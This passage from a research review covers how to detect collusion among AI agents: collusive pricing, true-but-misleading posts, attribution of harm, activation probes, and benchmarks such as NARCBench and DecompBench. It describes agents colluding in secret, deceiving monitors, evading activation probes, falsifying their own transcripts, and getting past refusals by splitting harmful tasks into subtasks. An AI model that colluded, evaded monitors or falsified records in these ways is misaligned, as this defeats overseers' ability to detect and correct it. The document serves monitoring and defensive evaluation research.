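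Among models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, most agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so threatening messages again predicted action poorly.

Customers pay the higher price either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A regulator could try to break up an enforced cartel by making it easier for members to cheat. If prices are high because agents misunderstand the market, someone has to correct the agents.

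An agent's written reasoning can be accurate without revealing collusion. Lee and Park compared nine models' written reasons for their prices with the factors that statistically predicted those prices. In markets with three firms, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, yet it still kept prices above the competitive level. An accurate statement that it was watching its rivals' prices would fit competition as well as collusion.

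Lee and Park state in their subtitle that monitoring an agent's reasoning cannot detect collusion, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate with its rivals, which is what a monitor would look for. In their conclusion, they say only that such monitoring cannot be the sole safeguard.

Regulators usually cannot copy a real market to run Tran and Yu's test. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, propose auditing a seller's own records instead. Their test estimates the seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned with different prices. A competitive seller should have little regret, while one that keeps passing up profitable price cuts may be colluding. Regret is hard to estimate because nobody observes how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not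 charge, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) explains. The pricing software therefore has to record extra data.

Comparing many markets can reveal an effect that no single seller's records show. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after two local rivals both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Experiments with identical agents may exaggerate the risk of collusion. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), high prices are harder to sustain when some agents weigh immediate profit more heavily than others, because those agents have more reason to undercut.

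### True statements that create a false belief

Messages can also mislead a monitor when every one of them is true. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, study colluding agents that select and arrange accurate posts so that a reader draws a false conclusion. Each post satisfies *local truth*, meaning that it is consistent with the facts. Together, the posts E form a *global lie* if they make a false explanation more believable than the true one:

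P(false explanation | E) > P(true explanation | E).

For example, one post might say that a police officer was present when an attack began, and another that the officer later died. A reader may conclude that the officer was the first victim, although neither post gives the order of the deaths. In the three-agent firm, the access agent might read that an auditor has requested the quarterly report and that the report uses the customer folder. Both statements could be true even if the auditor isn't allowed to see the whole folder.

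In a larger follow-up, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six public events. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. On one of the events, the full team of colluding agents persuaded its readers 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single agent with one prompt. Some rumours turn out to be true, so these figures measure how often the readers accepted unsupported claims, not necessarily false ones.

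Checking with more agents gave little protection. The researchers had five agents read the same posts separately, then took a majority vote or asked another model to review the agents' reports alongside the posts. Acceptance remained above 50% with either method. The five agents' agreement added little because they had all relied on the same evidence. An auditor should therefore count independent sources rather than agents who agree.

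Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether each post supports a claim directly or only with an added assumption. It flags the claim if no single post supports it directly. Giving four models the result of this check improved their accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

This check suits simple facts, such as the number of hostages, and about three quarters of the rumours were of this kind. It is less suited to harmful plans divided among agents. Two logs may show a leak only when read together, so the monitor could reject a correct conclusion. In such cases, the monitor would have to check whether the logs together support the link between them.

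### Finding out who contributed

The reader agents in these experiments spread unsupported claims without knowing that anyone had arranged the evidence. Hu and colleagues call them *implicit colluders*, to distinguish them from the *explicit colluders* that set out to deceive. An investigator has to assess separately how much an agent contributed to the harm and whether it knew the purpose.

One way to measure an agent's contribution is to rerun the task without it and see whether the harm still occurs. Suppose the customer folder is already open, and a theft requires the reporting agent to copy the records and the mailing agent to send them. Removing either agent prevents the leak, so the test attributes 100% of the harm to each, for a total of 200%. But if either of two agents could copy the records, removing only one would not prevent the leak, so the test gives both a contribution of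 zero.

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the harm so that the shares add up to 100%. Let v(G) be the harm that a group of agents G can cause. If the agents join the group one at a time, each agent's credit is the increase in v when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

For the two-agent theft, v is 1 if both agents are present and 0 otherwise. There are two orders:

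- If the reporting agent joins first, v stays at 0. It rises to 1 when the mailing agent joins, so the mailing agent gets the credit.
- If the mailing agent joins first, the reporting agent gets the credit.

Each agent therefore has a share of ½. The calculation uses only what each group could do, so the shares would be the same if the reporting agent knew about the theft and the mailing agent believed it was helping an auditor. By the same argument, agents that are all necessary have equal shares, however many there are.

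| Case | Harm prevented by removing the agent | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and mailing agents both necessary | 100% for each | 1/2 each |
| Either of two reporting agents, plus the mailing agent | 0% for each reporting agent, 100% for the mailing agent | 1/6 for each reporting agent, 2/3 for the mailing agent |

Calculating Shapley shares takes a lot of computation. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups, and an investigator would have to run each group several times because language models behave differently from run to run. For the roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, an investigator could test only a small sample of the possible groups.

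The results also depend on what replaces a removed agent. Removing the mailing agent without a replacement stops all of the firm's email, so investigators cannot tell whether that agent's behaviour made the difference. They can find out by substituting an agent that checks every recipient.

A large contribution does not show that an agent did anything wrong. In the experiments with true posts, Hu and colleagues identified the post that most increased a model's belief when the model read it alone. Deleting that post from the full set weakened belief more than deleting a random one. But valid evidence produced similar patterns when they repeated the analysis in artificial worlds where they knew all the facts.

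### Using a language model to identify the culprit

A language model can identify a suspect agent from a trace without rerunning anything. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this approach, hid one malicious agent in each group. The detector compared each agent's behaviour with its initial behaviour, then sent it increasingly specific questions. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, ranged from about 65 to 81 for agents that concealed their intentions. Agents that only wasted time were the hardest to identify because their answers were usually correct.

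Removing the malicious agent improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic. It worsened results in programming tasks, perhaps because the group had lost a useful agent.

*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) examined trivia teams of three people and one AI assistant. The assistant was helpful for 10 rounds and then harmful for 15. Monitoring models received the players' messages, choices and levels of trust in one another, but not the questions. Given ten rounds, the two best models, o3 and GPT-4.1, classified the assistant's behaviour correctly 82% and 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Given only one round, every model without extra training classified all the behaviour as harmless.

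Training GPT-4.1 mini on 50 single rounds raised its recall from zero to 100%, but its false-positive rate was 17.8%. Requiring three flagged rounds before accusing the assistant gave about 78% accuracy. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, so newer monitors may do better.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the monitors could see the correct answers. If they could, they might have noticed that the assistant was giving bad advice, and the test would be weaker evidence of how well monitors can detect intent from behaviour alone.

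Neither study tested colluding agents. Xie and colleagues assumed one malicious agent, and the monitors in the trivia test only had to decide whether a known assistant was being harmful. Two colluding agents could support each other's accounts, and a model built to find one culprit might flag only the more talkative of them.

### Establishing what an agent knew

To find out whether the mailing agent knew about the theft, an investigator should start with everything it had read before sending the file. A message describing the plan would show that the agent had the information, but not that it understood it. It would be stronger evidence of knowledge if the agent then hid the file's origin from other agents. The lack of a message about the plan is weaker evidence that the agent didn't know, because it could have worked out the purpose from other clues or learned of it through an unlogged channel.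 Some knowledge may also be visible mainly in the model's internal activations.

An investigator could also replay the task with the true purpose stated plainly. If the agent then usually refuses to send the file, it probably did not understand the purpose the first time. If it still sends the file, the result is harder to interpret. An agent that continues after being told the purpose, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's replays, may still not have known the purpose the first time.

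The answers lead to different repairs. Because the theft required both agents, the firm could prevent a repeat by adding a check to either the copying or the sending. If only the reporting agent knew the purpose, the firm should examine where that agent got its instructions. In that case, retraining the mailing agent to refuse criminal requests would not help, because it did not know it was assisting a theft.

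## Reading signals inside several models at once

An agent may know about a harmful plan without mentioning it in any message. Some of that knowledge may still show up in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to detect a property, such as whether an agent is colluding. Because a coordinated plan involves several agents, a monitor must combine the probe scores from all of them into one judgement about the group.

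### From activations to a score

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers. In Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, each list has 5,120 numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a list had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, and the weights were 0.8 and −0.6, the score would be

0.8 × 1.2 + (−0.6) × (−0.5) = 1.26.

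Rose and colleagues recorded activations from colluding and honest agents in the same discussions, labelled them, and fitted the probe's weights to give the colluders higher scores. They read the activations at the end of each agent's public message, in five layers near the middle of the model. Running a probe takes little compute because the model has already produced the activations, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

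A high probe score from one agent is weak evidence that it is colluding. Mohsin and Rahman note in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) that probes for lying also react to honest text that discusses deception. False alarms add up over many agents, as they do over the messages in a long trace. Agents that are colluding may each score only slightly above normal, in which case the evidence is convincing only when a monitor considers their scores together.

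### Testing for an unknown group

Rose and colleagues' framework, HELIOS, treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses:

- H₀: no agents are colluding.
- H₁: some group of two or more agents is colluding, but the monitor does not know which group.

Five agents have 2⁵ = 32 subsets. Excluding the empty set and the five single agents leaves 26 possible colluding groups.

For each group, the monitor can calculate how many times as likely the scores are if that group is colluding as they are if nobody is. Suppose that honest agents' scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that collusion raises the mean to 2. An agent with score s then contributes a factor of

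r = exp(2s − 2),

and a group's likelihood ratio is the product of its members' factors. Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, give the general formula, in which a shift of μ produces a factor of exp(μs − μ²/2).

The *generalised likelihood-ratio test* uses the largest of the 26 ratios, which belongs to the group that fits the scores best. The *average likelihood ratio* uses the mean of all 26. Here are both for two invented sets of scores:

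| | One very high score | Three moderate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 0, 0 |
| Agents' factors | 403, then 0.135 each | 4.48 for three agents, 0.135 for two |
| Ratio for the best-fitting group | 55 | 90 |
| Average ratio over 26 groups | 10.3 | 7.6 |

The agent with a score of 4 needs a partner, and every possible partner looks honest, so four pairs fit equally well, each with a ratio of 55. The generalised test uses only one of these pairs, while the average includes all four. When three agents have moderate scores, one group of three fits much better than any other. The generalised test uses that group's ratio alone, but the average is lower because it includes groups that fit poorly.

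The two tests therefore rank the cases in opposite orders. If only one case is real collusion, one of the tests will rank the false alarm higher, and which test does so depends on which case is real. The generalised test gives the same ranking when the shift is also fitted to the data instead of fixed at 2, with results of 55 and 99.

In theory, averaging is the better choice when the monitor knows a lot about the possible collusion. Addario-Berry and colleagues show that it minimises the sum of the false-positive rate and the average miss rate if the size of the shift is known and all possible groups are equally large and equally likely, but a monitor will rarely know all this.

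Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, studied a related problem, in which a signal occupies an unknown stretch of a long sequence. They proved that scoring only the best-fitting stretch is optimal just for the shortest signals, while averaging over all stretches is optimal for longer signals and only slightly worse for the shortest. There are many separate short stretches, so some will score highly by chance. A single threshold has to be high enough to exclude these, which makes longer signals harder to detect. Using a separate threshold for each length avoids this. A monitor could try the same for each group size, although the proof covers neighbouring observations and not arbitrary groups of agents.

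Rose and colleagues know of no test that is most powerful for every group size and signal strength. They define the average over groups but do not evaluate it, and they leave evaluation of the sequential versions to future work.

Both calculations remain practical with many agents. The best-fitting group of any given size consists of the agents with the highest scores, so a monitor need not check other groups of that size. To sum the ratios over all groups of two or more, the monitor can multiply together (1 + r) for every agent, where r is that agent's individual factor, then subtract 1 and the sum of the r values.

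### Committees, other tasks and a card game

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to find out whether probes trained on one kind of collusion can detect others. In most tests, four agents work together and two of them have secret instructions to collude and a private channel for planning. The benchmark has three parts:

- **Committee decisions.** The agents discuss a choice between two options and vote. In one scenario, a hospital committee has to choose which patient receives a liver, and the colluders favour the one preferred by a donor. There are 50 scenarios in 17 fields, each with a colluding and an honest version. The researchers trained the probes on these discussions, keeping only the 36 colluding runs in which the agents clearly coordinated and both voted as planned.
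- **Different tasks.** Six kinds of work, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting, test whether the probes still work when the agents' roles and outputs change.
- **Hidden signals.** In a blackjack game, one agent counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell its partner when to bet more. Each pair invents its own code, and there are 20 colluding and 20 honest games.

The researchers compared five rules for turning the agents' scores or activations into one result. *Peak Suspicion*, for example, uses only the highest score. It is equivalent to the generalised likelihood-ratio test if just one member of the colluding group has a raised score. *Deception Split* is equivalent to that test if the monitor knows the size of the group and collusion raises every member's score by the same amount. The table gives each rule's AUROC with Qwen3-32B, including a later test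 on collusion that nobody had instructed:

| Rule | What it uses | Different tasks | Card game | Uninstructed collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | Highest score | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Deception Split | Average of the two highest scores minus average of the two lowest | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier based on the scores' average and spread | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
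| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier that reads all the agents' activations, ordered by score | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | Average similarity between agents' activations | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

For every model, at least one rule reached 0.99 to 1.00 in the card game. On the different tasks, the best result was 0.93 with Llama 3.1 70B, 0.88 with Qwen3-32B, 0.86 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.72 with gpt-oss-20b. The gpt-oss result covers only three of the six kinds of task, because its agents refused to collude in the others or failed the researchers' checks.

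These best results are optimistic, because a firm would have to choose its rule before seeing an attack. With gpt-oss-20b, the five rules scored from 0.40 to 0.99 in the card game. The best rule, Activation Alignment, did no better than chance on the different tasks with Qwen3-32B.

Even with Llama, the best rule caught only 38% of colluding runs on the different tasks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test had 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 2.8%, and staying within 1% meant allowing none. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%.

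Detection on the different tasks also became harder with more agents. When Rose and colleagues used eight agents, two of them colluding, the AUROC of Deception Split with Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.58. In the card game, the AUROC of every rule stayed close to 1.00.

### What a transcript monitor could find in the card game

To see whether the conversations alone gave the colluders away, Rose and colleagues also had language models read the table talk. Qwen3-32B flagged only one of the 20 colluding games. The results for Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, depended on what the researchers told it:

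| What Claude Sonnet 5 had | Colluding games flagged, out of 20 | Honest games flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A request to look for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| A description of the card-counting threat | 19 | 9 |
| Examples from the committee discussions | 11 | 0 |
| Examples of card-counting conversations | 20 | 0 |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the probes, which had also learned only from committee discussions, and the probes did much better. But the last row shows that the conversations contained enough evidence to identify every colluding game. Claude had not known what to look for, and a firm that expected this kind of collusion could tell it.

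### Whether a probe reads the instruction or the decision

In NARCBench, the colluders have an instruction that the honest agents lack. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by detecting the instruction, whatever the agents decided to do. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording and giving all the agents in a run the same final request, but the colluders' instructions were still in their context. As a check, they trained a probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, and the probe could not do so. This result could not rule out the problem, because none of those agents had the instruction.

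To test this possibility, Mohsin and Rahman ran new committee discussions among Qwen3-14B agents. Some agents received the same instruction to collude as the colluders, plus a note saying that the agent had decided to refuse. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) instead flags agents whose activations differ from normal. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

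They then trained another probe with refusers among its harmless examples. Before the vote, it caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate and separated colluders from refusers almost perfectly. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and had the model reread the same public messages, the AUROC for colluders against refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. This may be partly because the probe wasn't trained on such shortened contexts.

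The activations contain some evidence of the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents identical prompts that let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. The probe still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone. Its best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, and training on more examples did not help.

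Mohsin and Rahman did not retest the card game. Its colluders also had instructions that the honest players lacked, so the near-perfect results there could have the same explanation.

A probe that recognises an instruction can still be useful when an attacker plants the instruction in a document that the monitor cannot read. It might also detect a harmful goal that an agent acquired in training. To test this second use, Mohsin and Rahman trained a model on colluders' replies until it pursued the same goal without any instruction. Their instruction-reading probe distinguished agents running this model from agents trained on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe may have detected the colluders' style rather than their goal, because the honest replies could have sounded different.

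Mohsin and Rahman also varied the number of colluders from one to seven. A test that compared groups of every size usually identified exactly the right agents before the vote, although this mostly means that it found the agents with the instruction. Using the single highest score to decide whether anyone was colluding caught 86% of attempts, about the same as the 85% caught using the best-fitting group.

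All of these methods look for agents that know about the plan. In the three-agent firm, the access agent believes it is serving a legitimate request, so its activations may contain no sign of the theft. The same may be true of sub-agents given a cover story, as GTG-1002's were. If only one agent knows the purpose, a test that looks for raised scores across a group is unlikely to detect the plan.

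### Collusion that nobody instructed

To test probes when there is no instruction for them to recognise, Rose and colleagues used an environment in which two agents check each other's work. A fault limits the length of the agents' messages, so neither can send enough for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway.

The last column of the table of rules shows that Sorted Concatenation reached 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the three rules based only on probe scores did no better than chance. The pattern the probes learned to detect in colluders therefore did not transfer, though the full activations may contain a weaker signal that did.

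These approvals may not have been collusion. The label required only one agent to approve work it could not verify, whereas Rose and colleagues define collusion as involving at least two agents. They acknowledge that the agents may simply have shown poor judgement.

Claude Sonnet 5 found that the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of the 229 rounds, which suggests that a transcript monitor would miss nearly all of them. But Mohsin and Rahman found that agents discussed collusion openly in episodes released by the environment's creators, so a simple word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89, while the researchers' probe reached 0.50. The two studies used different episodes, and Claude looked for coordination only in the agents' reasons for their verdicts and their later reflections, while the discussion that Mohsin and Rahman describe was in the agents' shared channel.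 A monitor should therefore read everything the agents write before concluding that they colluded silently.

Rose and colleagues also tried to reproduce the start of the Hugging Face incident, using a message board where one note asked other agents for help. In 1,152 runs of four gpt-oss-120b agents, only four agents posted a solution. The rules' AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four positive examples are too few to show whether the probes worked.

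### Agents that know about the monitor

An agent that knows about a probe might try to change its own activations. Rose and colleagues report that Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) found in *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations* that probes trained on the committee task still ranked most colluders above honest agents after the colluders learned of the monitoring. But recall at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

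Mohsin and Rahman saw the same pattern. Their monitor's recall fell from 87% to 71% when all the agents were warned that it was reading their activations, and to 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. Honest agents' scores fell as well, and false alarms almost disappeared, so lowering the threshold recovered much of the lost recall.

These agents had only a prompt to help them evade the probe. A model rewarded in training for low probe scores might learn to evade it much better, but neither Rose and colleagues nor Mohsin and Rahman tested this.

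### What a firm would need

A firm can read a model's activations only if it runs the model itself or the provider reads them on its behalf. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* notes that developers have this access to their own models, as does anyone running an openly available model. A firm that rents a closed model can read only the text it produces.

*AgentDecept* (2026) suggests a partial substitute, which is to feed transcripts of Gemini agents to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probe that model's activations. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.979 in detecting transcripts in which an agent had falsified something, but caught only 18.9% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. The method also cannot uncover anything Gemini left out of the text, because the open model reads only the transcript.

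Cost is a smaller obstacle. Google has used probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a combination that called a language model only when the probe was uncertain made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on every token of a large model. The system produced text 0.6% more slowly when serving 64 users at once, though the probe needed an additional graphics processor. Both probes look for misuse in one model's activations, so their success does not show that probes can reliably detect collusion.

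Each model also needs its own probe. Models have lists of different lengths, and the same position in two lists may not mean the same thing. For the message-board test, Rose and colleagues had to shorten Qwen's lists from 5,120 numbers to 2,880 to apply Qwen's probe to gpt-oss-120b. They call the result exploratory. A firm may need several probes even for one model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes matched to a known type of deception often do better than one general probe.

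A probe's threshold needs to be rechecked whenever the agents' task changes. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committee decisions to code review, its AUROC was 0.994, but a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest runs flagged 2.5%. When they moved a probe from code review to committee decisions, the threshold flagged 4.0% of honest runs. On the agents trained to collude without instructions, the old threshold caught every colluding run but also flagged 21% to 28% of the harmless ones. A firm can reset the threshold using only harmless runs from the new task, if it can be sure they are harmless.

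If the access, reporting and mailing agents run on models from three providers, no provider has all the activations. Each provider could run a probe and send the firm one score per message, which is all that Peak Suspicion and Deception Split need. The providers would have to convert their scores to a common scale, for instance by measuring how far each score is above the average for harmless traffic. Only Sorted Concatenation and Activation Alignment did better than chance on the uninstructed approvals, and they would be much harder to use because they need the activations themselves.

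## Designing an evaluation

In the committee experiments, a probe could score well by detecting an instruction that only the colluders had. Evaluations of other monitors have similar weaknesses. If harmful traces are longer than harmless ones, or involve different tools, a monitor can tell them apart without recognising a plan. Evaluators can remove many of these differences when building the test cases, but have to check for any that remain.

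### Who holds the plan and what the monitor may see

An evaluator should first decide whether a user, an outsider, one of the agents, or nobody knows the plan. Recall in one of these cases poorly predicts recall in another, as the intent monitor's failure on planted instructions showed.

The evaluator should also record which traces the monitor reads, when it reads them, and what other information it has beforehand. That information can matter as much as access to the traces, as it did for the monitor that had the family of encodings in Hu and Wang's tests.

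Software outside the agents' control should record the tool calls, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own transcripts.

### Harm that needs every part

A task tests whether a monitor can recognise a distributed plan only if the harm depends on several parts. Suppose the mailing agent can already read the customer folder. It could then leak the records alone, and the other two agents' steps would have nothing to do with the harm. An evaluator can find such faults by blocking one step at a time and running the task again:

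| Blocked step | What it means if the data still leaks |
|---|---|
| Opening the folder | The reporting agent already had access |
| Copying the records | The mailing agent can get the data another way |
| Sending the email | The agents have another route out of the firm |

Blocking the step is better than removing the agent, because removal would also stop the agent's other work. The evaluator should repeat each test many times, because 20 runs without a leak are still compatible with a leak rate of up to 14%.

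Each part should also look harmless by itself, and the judge that checks this should not be one of the monitors being tested. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) divided 24 real cyberattack campaigns into fragments spread over separate sessions. A judge that reads one prompt at a time scores close to chance on these fragments by construction, so its failure is not a finding about such judges. Seven methods that looked for connections between sessions reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96, which is a more informative result.

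### A harmless partner for every harmful trace

For each theft scenario, the evaluator can build an audit scenario in which the agents open the same folder and copy the same records. A monitor that flags the copying in thefts will flag it about as often in audits, unless its input shows who asked for the records.

*ATBench* (2026) uses pairs of safe and unsafe traces and includes long traces with delayed triggers, and people checked the whole set. But it labels whole traces rather than individual steps, so it cannot measure whether a monitor flagged a plan in time.

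The test also needs ordinary traffic. Matched audits are much harder for the monitor to clear than most of a firm's work, so a false-positive rate based on them alone would overstate how often the monitor flags harmless work overall. Ordinary traffic alone wouldn't show how often the monitor interrupts auditors, so the evaluator should report the two rates separately.

### Changing only the view

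To find out whether merging the agents' traces helps, an evaluator should score the same plans both ways, with the same monitoring model and the same permitted false-positive rate. Suppose the results for 100 thefts are:

| | Flagged from separate traces | Not flagged from separate traces |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged from the merged trace** | 60 | 17 |
| **Not flagged from the merged trace** | 3 | 20 |

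Recall is 77% with the merged trace and 63% with separate ones. Only the 20 thefts that one view catches and the other misses help show which is better. The merged trace catches 17 of these, and the separate traces catch 3. If neither view were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. If the evaluator had used a different set of 100 thefts for each view, a recall gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the evidence would be weaker despite using twice as many thefts.

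A merged trace also contains more text, which might change the monitor's scores for reasons unrelated to the plan. As a control, the evaluator can merge each agent's trace with two traces from unrelated work. If recall rises as much as it did when the agents' traces were merged with each other, the other agents' evidence did not cause the rise.

### Shortcuts in the data

R-Judge is a benchmark of recorded agent interactions that a monitor has to classify as safe or unsafe. Hu and Wang trained a classifier on only the length of each trace. Its AUROC was 0.940, about 96% of the score of a classifier given the full content. When the attacks had the same length as the harmless traces, the length-only classifier's AUROC fell to 0.500. The score of a monitor with a wider view also fell once lengths were matched, from 0.775 to 0.671, so length explained part of its apparent success.

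Testing on a new subject area would not have exposed the problem. The length classifier still reached 0.895 on areas absent from its training data, because harmful traces differed in length there too.

Other shortcuts do disappear in a new area. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) classified agent steps derived from AgentDojo by tool name alone, giving each step the more common label for its tool. This gave an F1 score of 0.901 when the training and test steps came from the same areas, but 0.495 when the test steps came from an area held out of training. Only 17% of the steps used a tool that also appeared in another area.

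A third set of checks is specific to distributed plans. The evaluator can combine the access agent's trace from one theft with the reporting agent's from a second and the mailing agent's from a third. Each trace is unchanged, but the emailed file no longer comes from the opened folder. A monitor that recognises the plan should give this mixture a lower score than the original thefts. Hu and Wang's check on assembled fragments did badly on a similar test, because it still scored highly when the fragments did not fit together. The evaluator can also let the theft go ahead but hide one agent's trace from the monitor. If the score stays the same, the monitor did not need that trace.

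The evaluator should also control for vocabulary. If a classifier that only counts words can separate the thefts from the audits, the evaluator should rewrite both from the same templates.

A monitor may not use a shortcut even when the data contains one. In LinuxArena, which tests agents in live software environments, attacks tended to have shorter commands, and average command length alone gave an AUROC of 0.910. But when Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared traces with commands of similar length, LinuxArena's own monitor still scored 0.896, while command length alone scored 0.607.

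A more direct test is to change the suspected cue and keep the rest of the case the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 64 steps from the AgentDojo set and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether to block each one. They renamed the tag around untrusted content in one version and gave the tools meaningless names in another. A placebo version changed only the spacing. They repeated each question three times because the model's answer can vary.

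The share of steps that Haiku blocked fell by 8.3 percentage points when the tag was renamed and rose by 11.5 when the tools were renamed. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so the changes affected only false positives. Neither edit had much effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, so an evaluator has to repeat the test for each monitor. The new tag made it clearer that the content was untrusted, so Haiku's response to it may have been partly justified.

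### DecompBench: whole and divided tasks

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built a benchmark called DecompBench to measure how much decomposition helps an attacker. It contains 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records or stealing documents, that use real databases, code repositories, file storage and messaging. Kothamasu and colleagues set four construction rules:

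- The whole task is harmful.
- It requires a sequence of steps that depend on one another.
- Each subtask looks harmless by itself.
- The whole task is too hard for a weak model with no safety training.

The evaluation began with 101 handwritten plans, each a graph showing which steps need the results of others. The steps were filled in from a catalogue of 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database. GPT-4o wrote the task descriptions, then divided each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six.

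As a check on the third rule, three safety models that were not used to build the benchmark classified all 1,522 subtasks. They rated about 97% as harmless. The remaining 3% is about 46 subtasks, so as many as 46 of the 253 tasks (18%) could contain a subtask that reveals the plan. A stricter check would count the tasks in which every subtask is rated harmless.

The graphs ensure that no single step completes the harm, but not that every step is necessary. Kothamasu and colleagues do not report removing steps one at a time, which would test whether each is necessary.

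One study tested seven models under two conditions. In the first, the agent received the whole task in a single prompt. In the second, it received each subtask in a new conversation, and only the files, records and settings it had changed carried over. A divided task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks.

| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
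|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Dividing the tasks removed most of the refusals for every model. It may also have made the work easier, because a whole task states only the goal while the subtasks spell out how to reach it. The results for Qwen3-Coder suggest that it did. The model attempted about three quarters of the whole tasks but completed only 16%, and dividing them doubled its completion rate. Giving agents all the subtasks in one prompt would help separate the two effects.

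The whole tasks were certainly hard. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed refused none of them and completed none.

An agent completed a task only if it passed every *checkpoint*, a yes-or-no condition on the result. Fixed rules decided about 75% of the checkpoints, for example by testing whether a certain database row existed. For another 13%, a program extracted a document or message and GPT-4o judged its content. GPT-4o judged the remaining 12% from the agent's trace. GPT-4o agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample of 150 checkpoints that involved its judgement. Fixed rules are safer where possible, because an agent may report success when nothing has changed. In one failed task, the agent misread a colleague's reply, passed the wrong value to every later step, and reported success throughout.

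### When an attack fails by itself

Depending on the model, 68% to 97% of failures on divided tasks came from agents that tried and made mistakes rather than refusing. Misusing a service was the most common cause for four of the seven models, though no single cause explained more than 30% of any model's failures. Agents also lost information between subtasks, or produced forged records that were too crude to pass. In 57% of 198 failures by GPT-5 mini, the first mistake came in the last third of the subtasks, when most of the preparation was already done.

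A monitor should get no credit for thefts that would have failed without it. Suppose 43 of 100 attempted thefts succeed without a monitor, about the rate for Claude Opus 5, and 30 succeed with one. The monitor prevented about 13 of the 43, or 30%. An evaluator who reports that it stopped 70% of thefts is also counting the 57 that would have failed anyway.

The test should include failed attempts. An agent that tried to steal data but mistyped a command took part in a harmful plan, and a stronger agent might succeed. The evaluator should calculate recall separately for completed attacks and failed attempts, and keep refusals in a separate group.

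The same distinction matters when comparing models, because a lower completion rate is evidence of better safety only when it comes from refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 20 percentage points fewer divided tasks than GPT-5 mini, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Based on their figures, refusals appear to account for 11 of those points and execution mistakes for the other nine.

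DecompBench measures whether agents refuse, and it has no harmless tasks. To test monitors with it, an evaluator would have to add legitimate tasks that involve the same subtasks.

### What counts as one case

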